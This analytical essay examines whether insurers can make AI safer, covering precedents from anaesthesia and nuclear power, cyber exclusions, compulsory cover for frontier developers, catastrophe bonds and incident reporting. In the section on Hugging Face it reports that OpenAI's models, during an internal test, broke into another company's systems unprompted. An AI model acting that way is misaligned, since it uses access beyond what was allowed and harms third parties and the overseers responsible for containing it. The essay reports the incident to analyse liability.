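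Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, death and permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 percent of claims. This fall in the share of severe claims is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share also falls if patients make more claims for minor injuries. For example, if there were 56 severe claims and 44 minor ones, a rise in minor claims to 119 would reduce the severe share to 32 percent even if the number of severe injuries stayed the same.

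Premiums are better evidence. Anaesthetists' premiums fell substantially, even relative to those of other doctors, although the average payment on a successful claim rose. An insurer that pays more per claim can normally charge less only if it has fewer claims to pay. Other doctors faced the same courts, so something in anaesthesia had probably improved.

Death rates fell partly because of new equipment. In those decades hospitals adopted monitors that continuously measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, along with better drugs and training. Doctors could learn from the project why a monitor mattered, and a discount could speed up its adoption, but insurers did not invent it. The comparison of death rates also covers whole decades, so it includes any improvement made before the recommendations reached operating theatres. Trout and colleagues say the project and doctor-owned insurers are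 widely regarded as a major driver of the fall. It seems fairer to credit insurers with speeding up an improvement that the profession led.

### What the successes had in common

The cases differ in four ways that seem to matter:

| | Fire and electricity | Anaesthesia | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hazard stay the same? | Mostly: bad wiring overheats for the same reasons every year | Mostly: patients' bodies do not change | No: attackers adapt to each new defence |
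| Do insurers pool what they learn? | Yes, through UL and the fire codes | Yes, through closed claims | Little before 2021, when large insurers formed a data partnership, CyberAcuView |
| Can an outsider check the precautions? | Yes: a mark, a sprinkler or a brick wall | Largely, from equipment and records | Only partly, by scanning from outside |
| Can a customer avoid the rules by changing insurer? | Rarely, once the code is law | Less easily, because one society advises the whole profession | Often |

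Insurers also need to gain more from preventing harm than from fighting claims. In the 1910s, American states made employers clearly liable for injuries to their workers. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery contributed. Cyber insurers, by contrast, could save money by keeping evidence out of the record, and AI insurers may be tempted to do the same.

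### Does AI deployment meet the conditions?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to manage the risk of self-driving car crashes reasonably well, because crashes are hard to hide and frequent enough to measure. They are much less hopeful that insurers can manage the risks of chatbots and AI agents.

The hazard from those systems changes quickly, as it does in cyber, but often because the technology develops rather than because attackers adapt. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a discount, should in theory be easier to predict than attacks, but they think AI develops too fast for this to help much. They may be too pessimistic about precautions, which can remain useful after the technology changes. Multi-factor authentication still works after many changes in how criminals attack. Similarly, a limit on the payments an agent can make caps the loss whichever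 model the agent runs on, so an insurer can require one without predicting what the next model will do. It is harder to think of an equally durable precaution against defamation, other than restricting what the chatbot may discuss.

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should find it easier to pool data on AI than on cyber risks. Data on how often a model makes things up are no use to a hacker and reveal nobody's personal details. They also go out of date within months, so an insurer gains less by hoarding them. But a record of how often a company's chatbot was wrong would be extremely useful to someone suing that company, and fear of lawsuits kept cyber investigators' findings off the record.

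The Closed Claims Project eased that problem by working from finished cases. AI insurers could do the same, but a lawsuit can take years, and by then the model involved may no longer be in use. They would learn faster from near misses and test results, but customers have little reason to share these unless their policy or the law requires it.

Outsiders can check AI systems better than Schwarcz and Wolff suggest. An insurer can look for basic gaps in security, such as poor controls on who can use a system. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 97 percent of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI system lacked proper controls of this kind, which they take as a sign of how hard AI is to secure. Trout adds that testing a live AI system is cheap, whereas nobody can stress-test a working nuclear plant. But two deployers can set up the same model differently, so an insurer may need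 to test each setup, while a UL certification covers every lamp made to the same design.

AI insurance does worst on price competition. A vendor that dislikes AIUC's tests can buy a policy from Corgi in minutes, much as cyber customers could choose the insurer with the shortest questionnaire. Antitrust law stops rival insurers from agreeing on minimum requirements, though it leaves room for them to share loss data. Trout and colleagues therefore want reinsurers to enforce minimum requirements. Reinsurers receive about half of cyber insurers' premiums, so they could have insisted on better controls years before the ransomware losses, but they did not. Reinsurers that back AI policies could refuse to support any insurer that skips testing. They would have less influence over Corgi, whose group includes its own reinsurers.

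## Can insurance restrain the companies that build frontier models?

Reinsurers have even less influence over frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general AI models. These companies have little coverage compared with the claims they face, and the richest could pay very large claims without insurance.

### Claims far above the cover

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. One source said the figure was much lower, and all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's potential losses in court (Insurance Journal, 2025). Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported maximum cover. Anthropic was using its own money to help pay it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use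 investor funds*.

OpenAI probably could not have bought much more cover. According to PYMNTS, Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the market lacked "enough capacity" for model providers, meaning that insurers would not put enough money at risk. A large company can buy billions of dollars of property cover, CSIS notes, but frontier developers seem able to buy only the low hundreds of millions.

Even when a developer has insurance, its insurers may not pay. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of social media addiction claims, although the plaintiffs had alleged negligent design. Trout adds that developers' ordinary policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If someone used a model to shut down a power grid, the developer's policy would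 probably pay nothing, whatever its limit.

### Which policy pays for Hugging Face?

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone telling them to.

Hugging Face's own cyber policy would normally pay to investigate and repair a break-in. But according to Rosanes in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, most such policies require a human intruder or malicious code that a human deployed. Under that wording, the insurer could argue that no attack took place. A policy that simply covers "unauthorised access" should avoid the problem.

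To collect from OpenAI's insurers, Hugging Face would first need a valid claim against OpenAI. The two companies had no contract, so Hugging Face would probably have to show that OpenAI was negligent in containing its models. The insurers could still dispute coverage, because E&O policies usually pay for losses to clients and CGL policies don't count data as tangible property. CSIS also warns that cyber and technology E&O policies may not pay for what a rogue agent does if they define "user" to include only employees and contractors.

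Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of the models' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report. Even if a liability policy covered the break-in, it might not pay for the computing power, because the computing power would protect others from future attacks rather than compensate Hugging Face for this one.

Neither company had announced an insurance claim when Rosanes wrote about the case in August. OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks to secure its research systems, but Rosanes does not mention any insurer asking it to.

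### Paying from their own funds

OpenAI has discussed putting investors' money into a captive, an in-house insurer like Google's. The company had raised about $60 billion from investors at the time of those discussions, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Microsoft and Meta have used captives too. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition" because the money never leaves the group.

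This is also why a captive has so little influence over its parent. Suppose it charges the parent $30 million a year and offers a $10 million discount for more safety testing. The parent would save $10 million, but the captive would lose the same amount, so the discount gives the group no new reason to test. A captive could threaten to refuse cover, but its directors answer to the parent.

A developer that insures itself still has a reason to be careful, because a solvent company has to pay for the harm it causes. But it avoids the judgement of an outsider who would lose money if the developer were wrong about a risk. If the developer's captive insurer buys reinsurance, an outsider takes on part of the risk, though the developer can choose how much to reinsure.

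### Disasters larger than the company

Trout asked whether frontier developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, about the most cover a company can get by combining policies. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many smaller start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors, but the liability could scare those investors off. These judgements rest on figures from mid-2025, and both companies have grown enormously since.

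In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) made a lack of assets central to the case for compulsory insurance. In the later article he concludes, to his own surprise, that it is not the industry's main problem. He asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and he thinks they would not. That is only an intuition, but a company racing to build a technology this important probably does have other priorities.

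However, insurers will pay at most $20 billion, and a disaster could cost far more. In the AIUC-led report, Trout and colleagues warn that AI could help terrorists carry out a biological attack. For comparison, they estimate that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States. That is several times the value of the largest technology companies, and about nine times the $1.1 trillion that US property and liability insurers together hold to absorb losses. Even a developer worth $3 trillion could not pay the damages from a disaster of that size.

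Indirect losses make these estimates very uncertain. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, but only $56 billion of that was direct loss of life and property. Much of the rest came from fear. Insurers also withdrew terrorism cover, which lenders required, so major building projects stopped. Trout and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could wipe out several trillion dollars of economic output. At the 2001 ratio of total to direct losses, the total would be about $270 billion. For losses to reach trillions, the disaster would have to set off a general slump, perhaps by ending the investment boom in AI.

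### What an outside insurer could add

Trout's case for insuring developers rests mainly on three of the other causes of carelessness in his general framework.

The first is **competition**. Developers have a commercial reason to fund research that makes models invent fewer things, because it wins customers. Preventing a disaster that may never happen wins very few, and a start-up that falls behind its rivals may lose its investors long before any disaster. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling future superhuman systems. In one survey, 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. But researchers in most fields would probably like more research, and the survey did not measure what developers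 spend.

**Safety research is also easy to copy.** Suppose a $100 million project would save each of five developers $40 million in expected losses. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $200 million. Trout doesn't expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' products, since insurers would gain nothing from them.

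Finally, the company that builds the most powerful systems fastest may well be the most **overconfident** about their safety. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from either, but they don't share the founders' hopes and must put a price on the risk.

The best evidence that this helps comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation. An official report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. This may have been partly luck, because premiums also include a margin for profit and uncertainty, which makes the insurers' estimate look more pessimistic than it was.

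The nuclear industry also shows what companies can do when one firm's accident hurts them all. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. They also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). It accepts only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. INPO once got a plant owner's two most senior executives dismissed by showing the board and the federal regulator the warnings the executives had ignored.

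At the time of its accident, Three Mile Island had liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurers. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals do better than insurers with outside shareholders. But the operators formed their mutual just after a frightening accident, and a regulator could close their plants. Either fact might explain most of the improvement.

### Two ways to make developers insure

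Trout doubts that developers and insurers will arrange catastrophe cover by themselves. Overconfident founders buy too little insurance. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to sell a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Much above $500 million, he expects the market to fail. The government would therefore have to make insurance compulsory, and the effect would depend on the design:

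| | The mandate Trout rejects | The mandate Trout proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to buy | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many harms, most of them small and frequent | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers must cover infrastructure failure and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
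| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Highly rated insurers, but no captive that insures only its parent |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve very little. Insurers would compete for the new business by charging low prices, and would learn about the risk only as claims came in. Most policies would be too small to justify a thorough inspection. Insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed, and the largest developers would use their captives. Most of the money would go towards small accidents, which customers and existing insurers already give companies good reasons to prevent.

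Under the narrow mandate, hardly any existing insurer would want to sell the required policy. Trout sees this as an opportunity, because the developers would have to create a new insurer. They could form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow engineers from them. If the developers failed to agree, the government could make ordinary insurers form a joint underwriting association, which would pool the insurers' money and probably charge more than a mutual. Either way, there would be only one insurer, so a developer that disliked its safety requirements could not switch to a less strict one, whereas a vendor that dislikes AIUC's tests can go elsewhere.

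At an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the leading developers can afford. The cover would pay for only 2 percent of a $100 billion disaster, so its main value would be in getting an insurer with money at stake to study the danger.

A mutual would still have to deal with moral hazard. Suppose a $20 million precaution cuts a developer's yearly chance of causing a $2 billion loss from 3 percent to 1 percent. The precaution reduces the expected loss by $40 million, so a developer that paid its own claims would take it. If five developers share all losses equally through a mutual, the precaution saves that developer only $8 million, which is less than it costs. The other four save a total of $32 million, so they have good reason to require the precaution. But each may hesitate to vote for a rule that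 it would also have to follow, and some may vote for rules mainly to slow down a rival.

Relying on a single insurer gives Trout another reason to prefer strict liability. In a negligence case, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could reduce its claims by keeping everyone's standards low. Under strict liability, low standards would not reduce its claims.

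### Insurers first, then the industry, then the state

Even $2 billion policies would leave most of a very large loss uncovered. The usual model for covering the rest is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after insurers refused to cover nuclear power at a price electricity companies could afford. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of coverage: private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million after an accident, the nuclear industry as a whole pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest.

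Nuclear operators pay for the second layer of liability coverage only after an accident, when they split the bill. That layer is $13 billion, or about $130 million per reactor across roughly 100 reactors. Every operator therefore loses money if another operator's plant melts down, but Trout notes that this was not enough to make them police each other. The second layer dates from 1975, and operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

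Trout and colleagues outline a similar scheme for AI. Frontier developers would insure each other through a mutual, with help from ordinary insurers and reinsurers. Investors could take some of the risk, and the government would pay for losses above the private layers. In return, the government could charge premiums and demand better security. CSIS attributes specific amounts to their report, about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But Trout and colleagues give similar figures for the nuclear scheme and describe the proportions in their diagram as illustrative, so these amounts should not be read as a finished proposal.

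AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers use catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them 10 to 14 percent a year for the risk of losing their money.

| | Price-Anderson | Sketch by Trout and colleagues | Catastrophe bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays first | Private insurers, about $500 million | A mutual of developers, with insurers and investors | Investors, $350 million to $500 million at first |
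| Pays next | The nuclear industry, about $13 billion | Possibly other developers, if the law makes them share liability | Nobody |
| Pays the rest | The government | The government | Nobody |
| What triggers payment | Liability for a nuclear accident | Left for later work | A court award, a measured event, or total losses across the industry |

Each trigger for the bonds has a drawback. A court award is accurate but may take years. A measured event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would release the money quickly but might not match the harm. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments about which developer was to blame, but gives a careful developer less credit.

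Under the plan, an independent index would score each developer's safety precautions, and developers with better scores would pay investors less. But if five developers each paid $10 million a year, this incentive would be tiny. A good score that cut the rate on $100 million of bonds from 14 to 10 percent would save a developer $4 million. By one estimate that Trout cites, OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024.

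Investors also have reason to be wary because an AI catastrophe would probably bring down the price of AI shares just as the bondholders lost their money, whereas a hurricane rarely moves the stock market. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. It also argues that if the bonds failed to sell, this would signal that the risk was higher than developers assumed. But the bonds might equally fail to sell because investors could not understand them. Trout and colleagues point out that somebody would still have to audit the developers before selling the bonds, and that such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover.

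### Reactors stay where they are

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must. CSIS takes the idea seriously but doubts that the nuclear approach suits AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and regulated by one federal agency, and a meltdown is a single event at one site. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies that have no regulator in common.

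The objection is weaker against Trout's mandate than against a backstop for the whole economy. The mandate would apply to a few developers, who are even easier to find than reactors. Some of the disasters it is meant to address, such as a power grid failure, would also be single events. The comparison with reactors fails when many separate losses have one distant cause.

Suppose a coding model puts the same security flaw into the software of thousands of companies, and over six months criminals use it to steal $2 million from each of 800 of them, or $1.6 billion in total. If the thefts legally count as one event, the losses exceed a $500 million layer of private insurance, and somebody else has to pay the remaining $1.1 billion. If they count as 800 separate events, each loss is far below the limit, and the companies' ordinary insurers pay for everything they have not excluded.

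CSIS therefore wants Congress to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be, and who certifies them. Leaving such questions open can lead to long disputes. Merck's insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied to $1.4 billion of the drug company's losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and the two sides did not settle until January 2024.

Frontier models would also be harder to inspect than nuclear reactors, because a reactor changes little from year to year, while a developer may replace its main model within months. An insurer might learn more from how the developer tests its models and who can stop a release than from inspecting any one model.

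### Would a backstop make developers careless?

If the government pays for the worst disasters, developers have less reason to prevent them. Trout and colleagues say the federal terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy, provides evidence of this. They and CSIS prefer the nuclear scheme because the industry pays a great deal before the government pays anything.

Trout argued in 2024 that a cap on liability need not make a company less careful, because a company can't pay more than it has anyway. That holds for a developer with $2 billion, but not for the largest developers. If a developer with $300 billion in assets had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and had to pay for all the damage, a precaution that halved the chance would be worth $500 million a year to it. Under the nuclear scheme, insurers would pay the first $500 million, five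 developers would share the next $13 billion equally, and the government would pay the rest. The disaster would then cost the developer $2.6 billion, and the same precaution would be worth only $13 million a year.

Layers sized for nuclear power would therefore be far too small for companies this rich. Trout's 2024 paper recommends a cap well above what the developers could pay, and suggests that a cap much higher than $200 billion would not make them more careful. Insurers could not provide nearly that much cover, so the developers would have to provide most of it themselves.

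On the other hand, developers may already expect a rescue. Governments of both parties have come to treat AI as vital to the economy and national security, and no government can convincingly promise not to intervene after a catastrophe. If the government agreed to a backstop in advance, it could at least charge for the protection. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare one now and hold it back until there is enough data on losses. It adds that if private insurers manage without help, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But if developers took less care because they had it, the public would bear more risk from the first day.

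Charging developers more when their models do badly in safety tests would restore some of the lost incentive. Private insurers could not run all of those tests. Trout and colleagues point out that only a government can run classified tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and they suggest that the government share summary scores with insurers.

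## Are insurers faster than governments, and can they do without them?

Even people who want insurers to oversee AI developers expect governments to do some of the work, such as running classified weapons tests. They turn to insurers mainly because insurers seem quicker. *The coverage gap* contrasts an exclusion, which takes effect when a policy renews, with AI laws that are late or held up by disputes. The record of 2025 and 2026 supports only a narrower claim about insurers' speed.

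### The dates side by side

| | Insurers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | The EU AI Act's first bans take effect |
| July 2025 | ISO publishes its exclusion forms | The European Commission withdraws its AI Liability Directive |
| August 2025 | Insurers begin filing AI exclusions | EU rules for general-purpose AI take effect |
| September 2025 | | California's governor signs a frontier AI law |
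| January 2026 | Insurers can start using ISO's forms | Three US state AI laws take effect |
| February to May 2026 | AIUC insures ElevenLabs; HSB and Corgi launch AI cover; state approvals of exclusions become news | |
| June 2026 | CFC adds AI cover to seven product lines | The US forces Anthropic to withdraw two models |
| July 2026 | ISO confirms that it is drafting exclusions for AI agents | Illinois enacts a frontier AI law; the EU postpones its high-risk rules |
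| December 2027 and August 2028 | | The postponed EU rules are due |

The EU's bans on certain AI practices took effect eleven months before insurers could use ISO's forms. But insurers are ahead of the EU's rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. Those rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier a new regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to CSIS. By the earlier date, some American businesses will have renewed their policies twice, each time with an insurer that was free to add an AI exclusion.

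CSIS also treats the withdrawal of the EU's AI Liability Directive as a sign that lawmakers have stalled. The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI get compensation, and formally withdrew it in July 2025. But existing liability law stayed in place, and the EU had already extended its product liability rules to software and AI in 2024. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor whom CSIS quotes, expects little from that change because the revised rules keep the limits that made the old ones ineffective. Most European victims will still rely on the ordinary law of their own country.

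The American frontier laws are hard to compare with the exclusions because they cover different companies. Illinois requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to hire outside auditors. CSIS says that New York also requires audits, but *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats audits as the main difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York. These requirements don't apply to a hardware shop that rents a chatbot. The exclusions affected that shop first largely because these legislatures were not trying to regulate it.

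### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They were available again 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). By comparison, an insurer in New York must normally give a customer at least 60 days' notice before a new exclusion takes effect.

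President Trump had signed an executive order on the most powerful models less than two weeks before the withdrawal. It set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see new models before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The department could still act quickly because it already had export control powers. Insurers were quick for a similar reason, since they could already change their policies by filing a form. Neither had to wait for a new law, which would have taken far longer.

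The withdrawal also affected deployers more directly than any exclusion could. A company that ran its chatbot on Fable 5 would have had to find another model, whatever its insurance covered. But export controls are a crude way to govern everyday use of AI. They can take a model away from everyone, whereas an insurer could, in principle, tell one shop to stop its chatbot from answering questions about chemicals.

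### Refusing is quicker than setting standards

Insurers got widespread state approval for ISO's forms about nine months after ISO published them. The forms might then take up to a year to reach a customer, when the policy renews. That is fast for a rule that could affect businesses across the country, but insurers only had to agree on what they would not cover.

Standards take longer, because somebody has to work out which precautions prevent losses. AIUC had a detailed standard within about a year of its launch, but that standard, AIUC-1, applies only to vendors that seek certification. The EU's high-risk rules, when they finally take effect, will apply to every company within their scope, including those without insurance.

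Car insurance shows how slowly insurers can develop standards even in a large, settled market. Massachusetts made drivers buy liability cover in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually did the same. Car insurers did not found the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety until 1959. Its crash tests have influenced how manufacturers design cars.

Changes in conduct are harder to put dates on. No published study shows that the exclusions have caused any. AIUC's customers have fixed faults to get certified, but AIUC's founders are the only source for how much safer the customers' agents became. The best-documented quick change is still Anthropic's withdrawal of its models, which a government ordered.

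### What insurers need from the state

A liability insurer can only influence a company that might have to pay for harm, and courts and legislatures decide when a company has to pay. A California working group had suggested using insurance to make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. In their comments to the group, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI replied that companies have no reason to insure against harm they will never have to pay for.

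If AI companies can't be held liable for harm, compulsory insurance would not give insurers a reason to inspect them, because the insurers would expect no claims. Weil and Arnold list several ways liability can disappear, including gaps in the law, legal protection for companies that follow certain rules, and federal laws that override state ones.

Britain has such a gap. According to a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, UK law mostly treats AI as a service or digital content rather than a product. Someone injured by an AI system therefore has to prove negligence, even though the industry has no settled standard of care. Makers of self-driving cars, by contrast, are strictly liable when the car is driving itself, so insurers have much more reason to study these cars than chatbots.

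A delay in legislation can slow insurers down too, because some policies depend on a particular law. QBE's endorsement, for example, covers fines under the EU AI Act. When the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, it also postponed the fines for breaking them, so the endorsement has little to cover for those systems until December 2027.

State regulators also have to allow ISO's wording before most licensed insurers can use it, though they have rarely refused. No legislature voted on the exclusions, but they still relied on a legal process, and a state that disliked the result could change its rules.

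*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that insurers require customers to test and document their AI in return for cover, to complement regulation, not replace it. Insurers could use existing frameworks, such as the voluntary one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead of inventing their own. The article also recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed mortgage securities they did not understand, which made those securities more attractive to investors. Those insurers misjudged the risk even though their own money was at stake.

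### Who answers for the rules?

Underwriters answer to their employers for the loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims. State regulators check that insurers can pay claims and treat customers fairly, but generally do not tell insurers which risks to accept. CSIS concedes that leaving public safety standards to unelected people is uncomfortable.

Some of the good that AI does never appears in an insurer's accounts. For example, an advice charity's chatbot might help 1,000 families a year to claim benefits they would otherwise have missed, and give five families wrong advice that costs them money. An elected official could weigh the benefit to the 1,000 families against the harm to the five, but the charity's insurer would count only the five possible claims. If the insurer charges more to cover those claims, the charity can at least decide whether the chatbot is worth the price.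 If the insurer excludes them, the charity has to carry the risk itself or close the service.

CSIS replies that the alternative to insurers has often been outdated rules or none, and its main evidence is cybersecurity. Congress debated the subject from the mid-1990s into the 2020s, but the resulting measures covered only parts of it, such as health records, financial data and incidents at critical infrastructure. Meanwhile, according to CSIS, insurers determined how companies handled cybersecurity in practice.

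That example is weaker support than CSIS needs, because the same report later accepts Schwarcz and Wolff's view that cyber insurers largely failed as regulators. Congress may well have been slow, but insurers' speed didn't help much if they did little with the time. The reply works better for fire safety, where insurers wrote detailed codes and elected governments then decided whether to adopt them.

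A government that acts fast can also be hard to hold to account. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, and state legislatures do not vote on exclusions. Voters can still remove a president, and Anthropic could in principle have challenged the order in court. A customer who dislikes an exclusion can look for another insurer, but that helps little if every insurer uses the same ISO form.

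California could combine insurers and government in an unusual way, because it has the largest insurance market of any state and elects its insurance commissioner. CSIS suggests that the commissioner could encourage insurers to charge less, or restore cover, for AI systems that have passed a recognised check. Insurers would still set the price, but voters could remove a commissioner who had promoted a particular standard.

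### An incident database

CSIS wants NIST to run a database of AI incidents, as do Trout and colleagues, whose report brings together insurers, brokers and AI researchers. Their model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, many about near misses that no regulator would otherwise hear of. NASA removes the names of people who report, and they get some protection from penalties.

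CSIS proposes a voluntary channel for reporting routine incidents and a compulsory one for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. It argues that the voluntary channel needs no legislation. That is true of the database, but legislation may be needed to give companies a reason to report. Pilots use the aviation system because reporting can spare them penalties. NIST does not penalise companies for AI mistakes, so it cannot offer them the same incentive. Companies mostly fear that a plaintiff's lawyer will obtain their reports, and CSIS acknowledges that protecting reports from lawsuits would take a statute. Without one, a vendor whose chatbot had given dangerous advice would probably not report it.

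Schwarcz and Wolff support compulsory reporting for a different reason. They doubt that insurers can make AI safer, and think governments wasted twenty years assuming that cyber insurers would collect the data themselves, before Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring cyber incident reports. They praise California's 2025 law for concentrating on reporting, even though it limits penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people. Weil and Arnold would keep the reporting but object to relying on it alone, because years of clear evidence about climate change did not make fossil fuel companies pay for the damage.

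The reporting laws passed or proposed so far would do little for insurers who cover ordinary businesses. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would make frontier developers report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours. These include the theft of a model, a loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage from a single incident. An injury to one customer by a hardware shop's chatbot would not qualify. To price cover for that shop, an underwriter needs data on thousands of small incidents and on the total number of chatbot conversations, because 100 harmful answers in a million conversations is a rate a thousand times higher than 100 in a billion.

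A database of small incidents would also miss some. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI. This should matter less for chatbots, since customers usually know they were talking to one.

### Making insurers say what they cover

To deal with silent cyber cover, Lloyd's of London directed its insurers in July 2019 to state in each policy whether it included or excluded cyber losses. It phased in the requirement across different kinds of insurance from January 2020. CSIS wants American regulators to set a similar deadline for AI, and Trout and colleagues suggest that Lloyd's and Britain's insurance regulator issue a similar notice for AI.

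This would leave some customers worse off, because an insurer that has to either cover AI or exclude it will probably exclude it if it cannot price the risk. The hardware shop might have won a dispute over a policy that did not mention AI, but it will lose one over a policy that excludes AI by name. CSIS accepts that exclusions would increase but expects customers who can see a gap in their cover to buy insurance for it. That happened with cyber insurance, although mostly among large companies.

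The stronger argument is that an exclusion can make companies more careful only if their owners know about it. A plain statement on the first page of the policy, "This policy does not pay for harm caused by AI", would do more for safety than the same exclusion on page 60. CSIS does not specify where the statement should go, and burying it in an endorsement would leave owners as uninformed as they are now.

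The deadline is one of three tasks CSIS would give to a joint review by the states, which the NAIC, the state regulators' association, would convene with federal officials. The group would also recommend how broad exclusions should be and map what businesses across the country can no longer insure. Each state now judges the same wording separately. The NAIC's December 2023 bulletin on AI covers insurers' own use of AI, not how they insure other companies' use of it.

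The best reason to hold the review soon is that ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. If the states objected to a phrase such as "actual or alleged use" before ISO finished, only one draft would need to change. Afterwards, they would have to deal with filings from dozens of insurers in 50 states. However, the NAIC can only make recommendations, and a state that approves almost everything might continue to do so.

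A map based on filings would have the same weakness as the existing counts, which record the exclusions insurers may use rather than those they do use. Trout and colleagues have a more useful proposal. They suggest that the NAIC collect market-wide figures on AI cover, possibly including the number of policies in force, premiums and claims. If insurers also had to report how many policies carried an AI exclusion, regulators could tell how many businesses had lost cover.

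### Licensed verifiers

The most ambitious proposal is to license private bodies that check AI systems, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The idea draws on work by Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance, and Dean Ball, a policy writer. Government chooses the outcomes it wants and licenses competing verifiers, which work out how to test for them. An insurer could then rely on a verifier's report instead of trying to inspect every customer. Three versions were furthest along in 2026:

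| | Connecticut | Ohio | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; the pilot starts on 1 October 2027 | Still in committee in early August 2026 | Before House committees |
| Who licenses | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five IVOs | Attorney general | Commerce Department |
| Who uses an IVO | Companies that volunteer | Companies that want protection from lawsuits | The very largest frontier developers, by law |
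| Effect in court | A company can show the verification as evidence in some private lawsuits | The law presumes that the company is not liable | No special protection in the main verification duties |

Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant to become a verifier proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. This gives verifiers more freedom than supporters suggest when they describe the state as setting the safety goals. Fathom, the nonprofit behind the IVO model, described it that way when the legislature passed the bill. If the department has little technical expertise, the verifiers will in effect write the standards.

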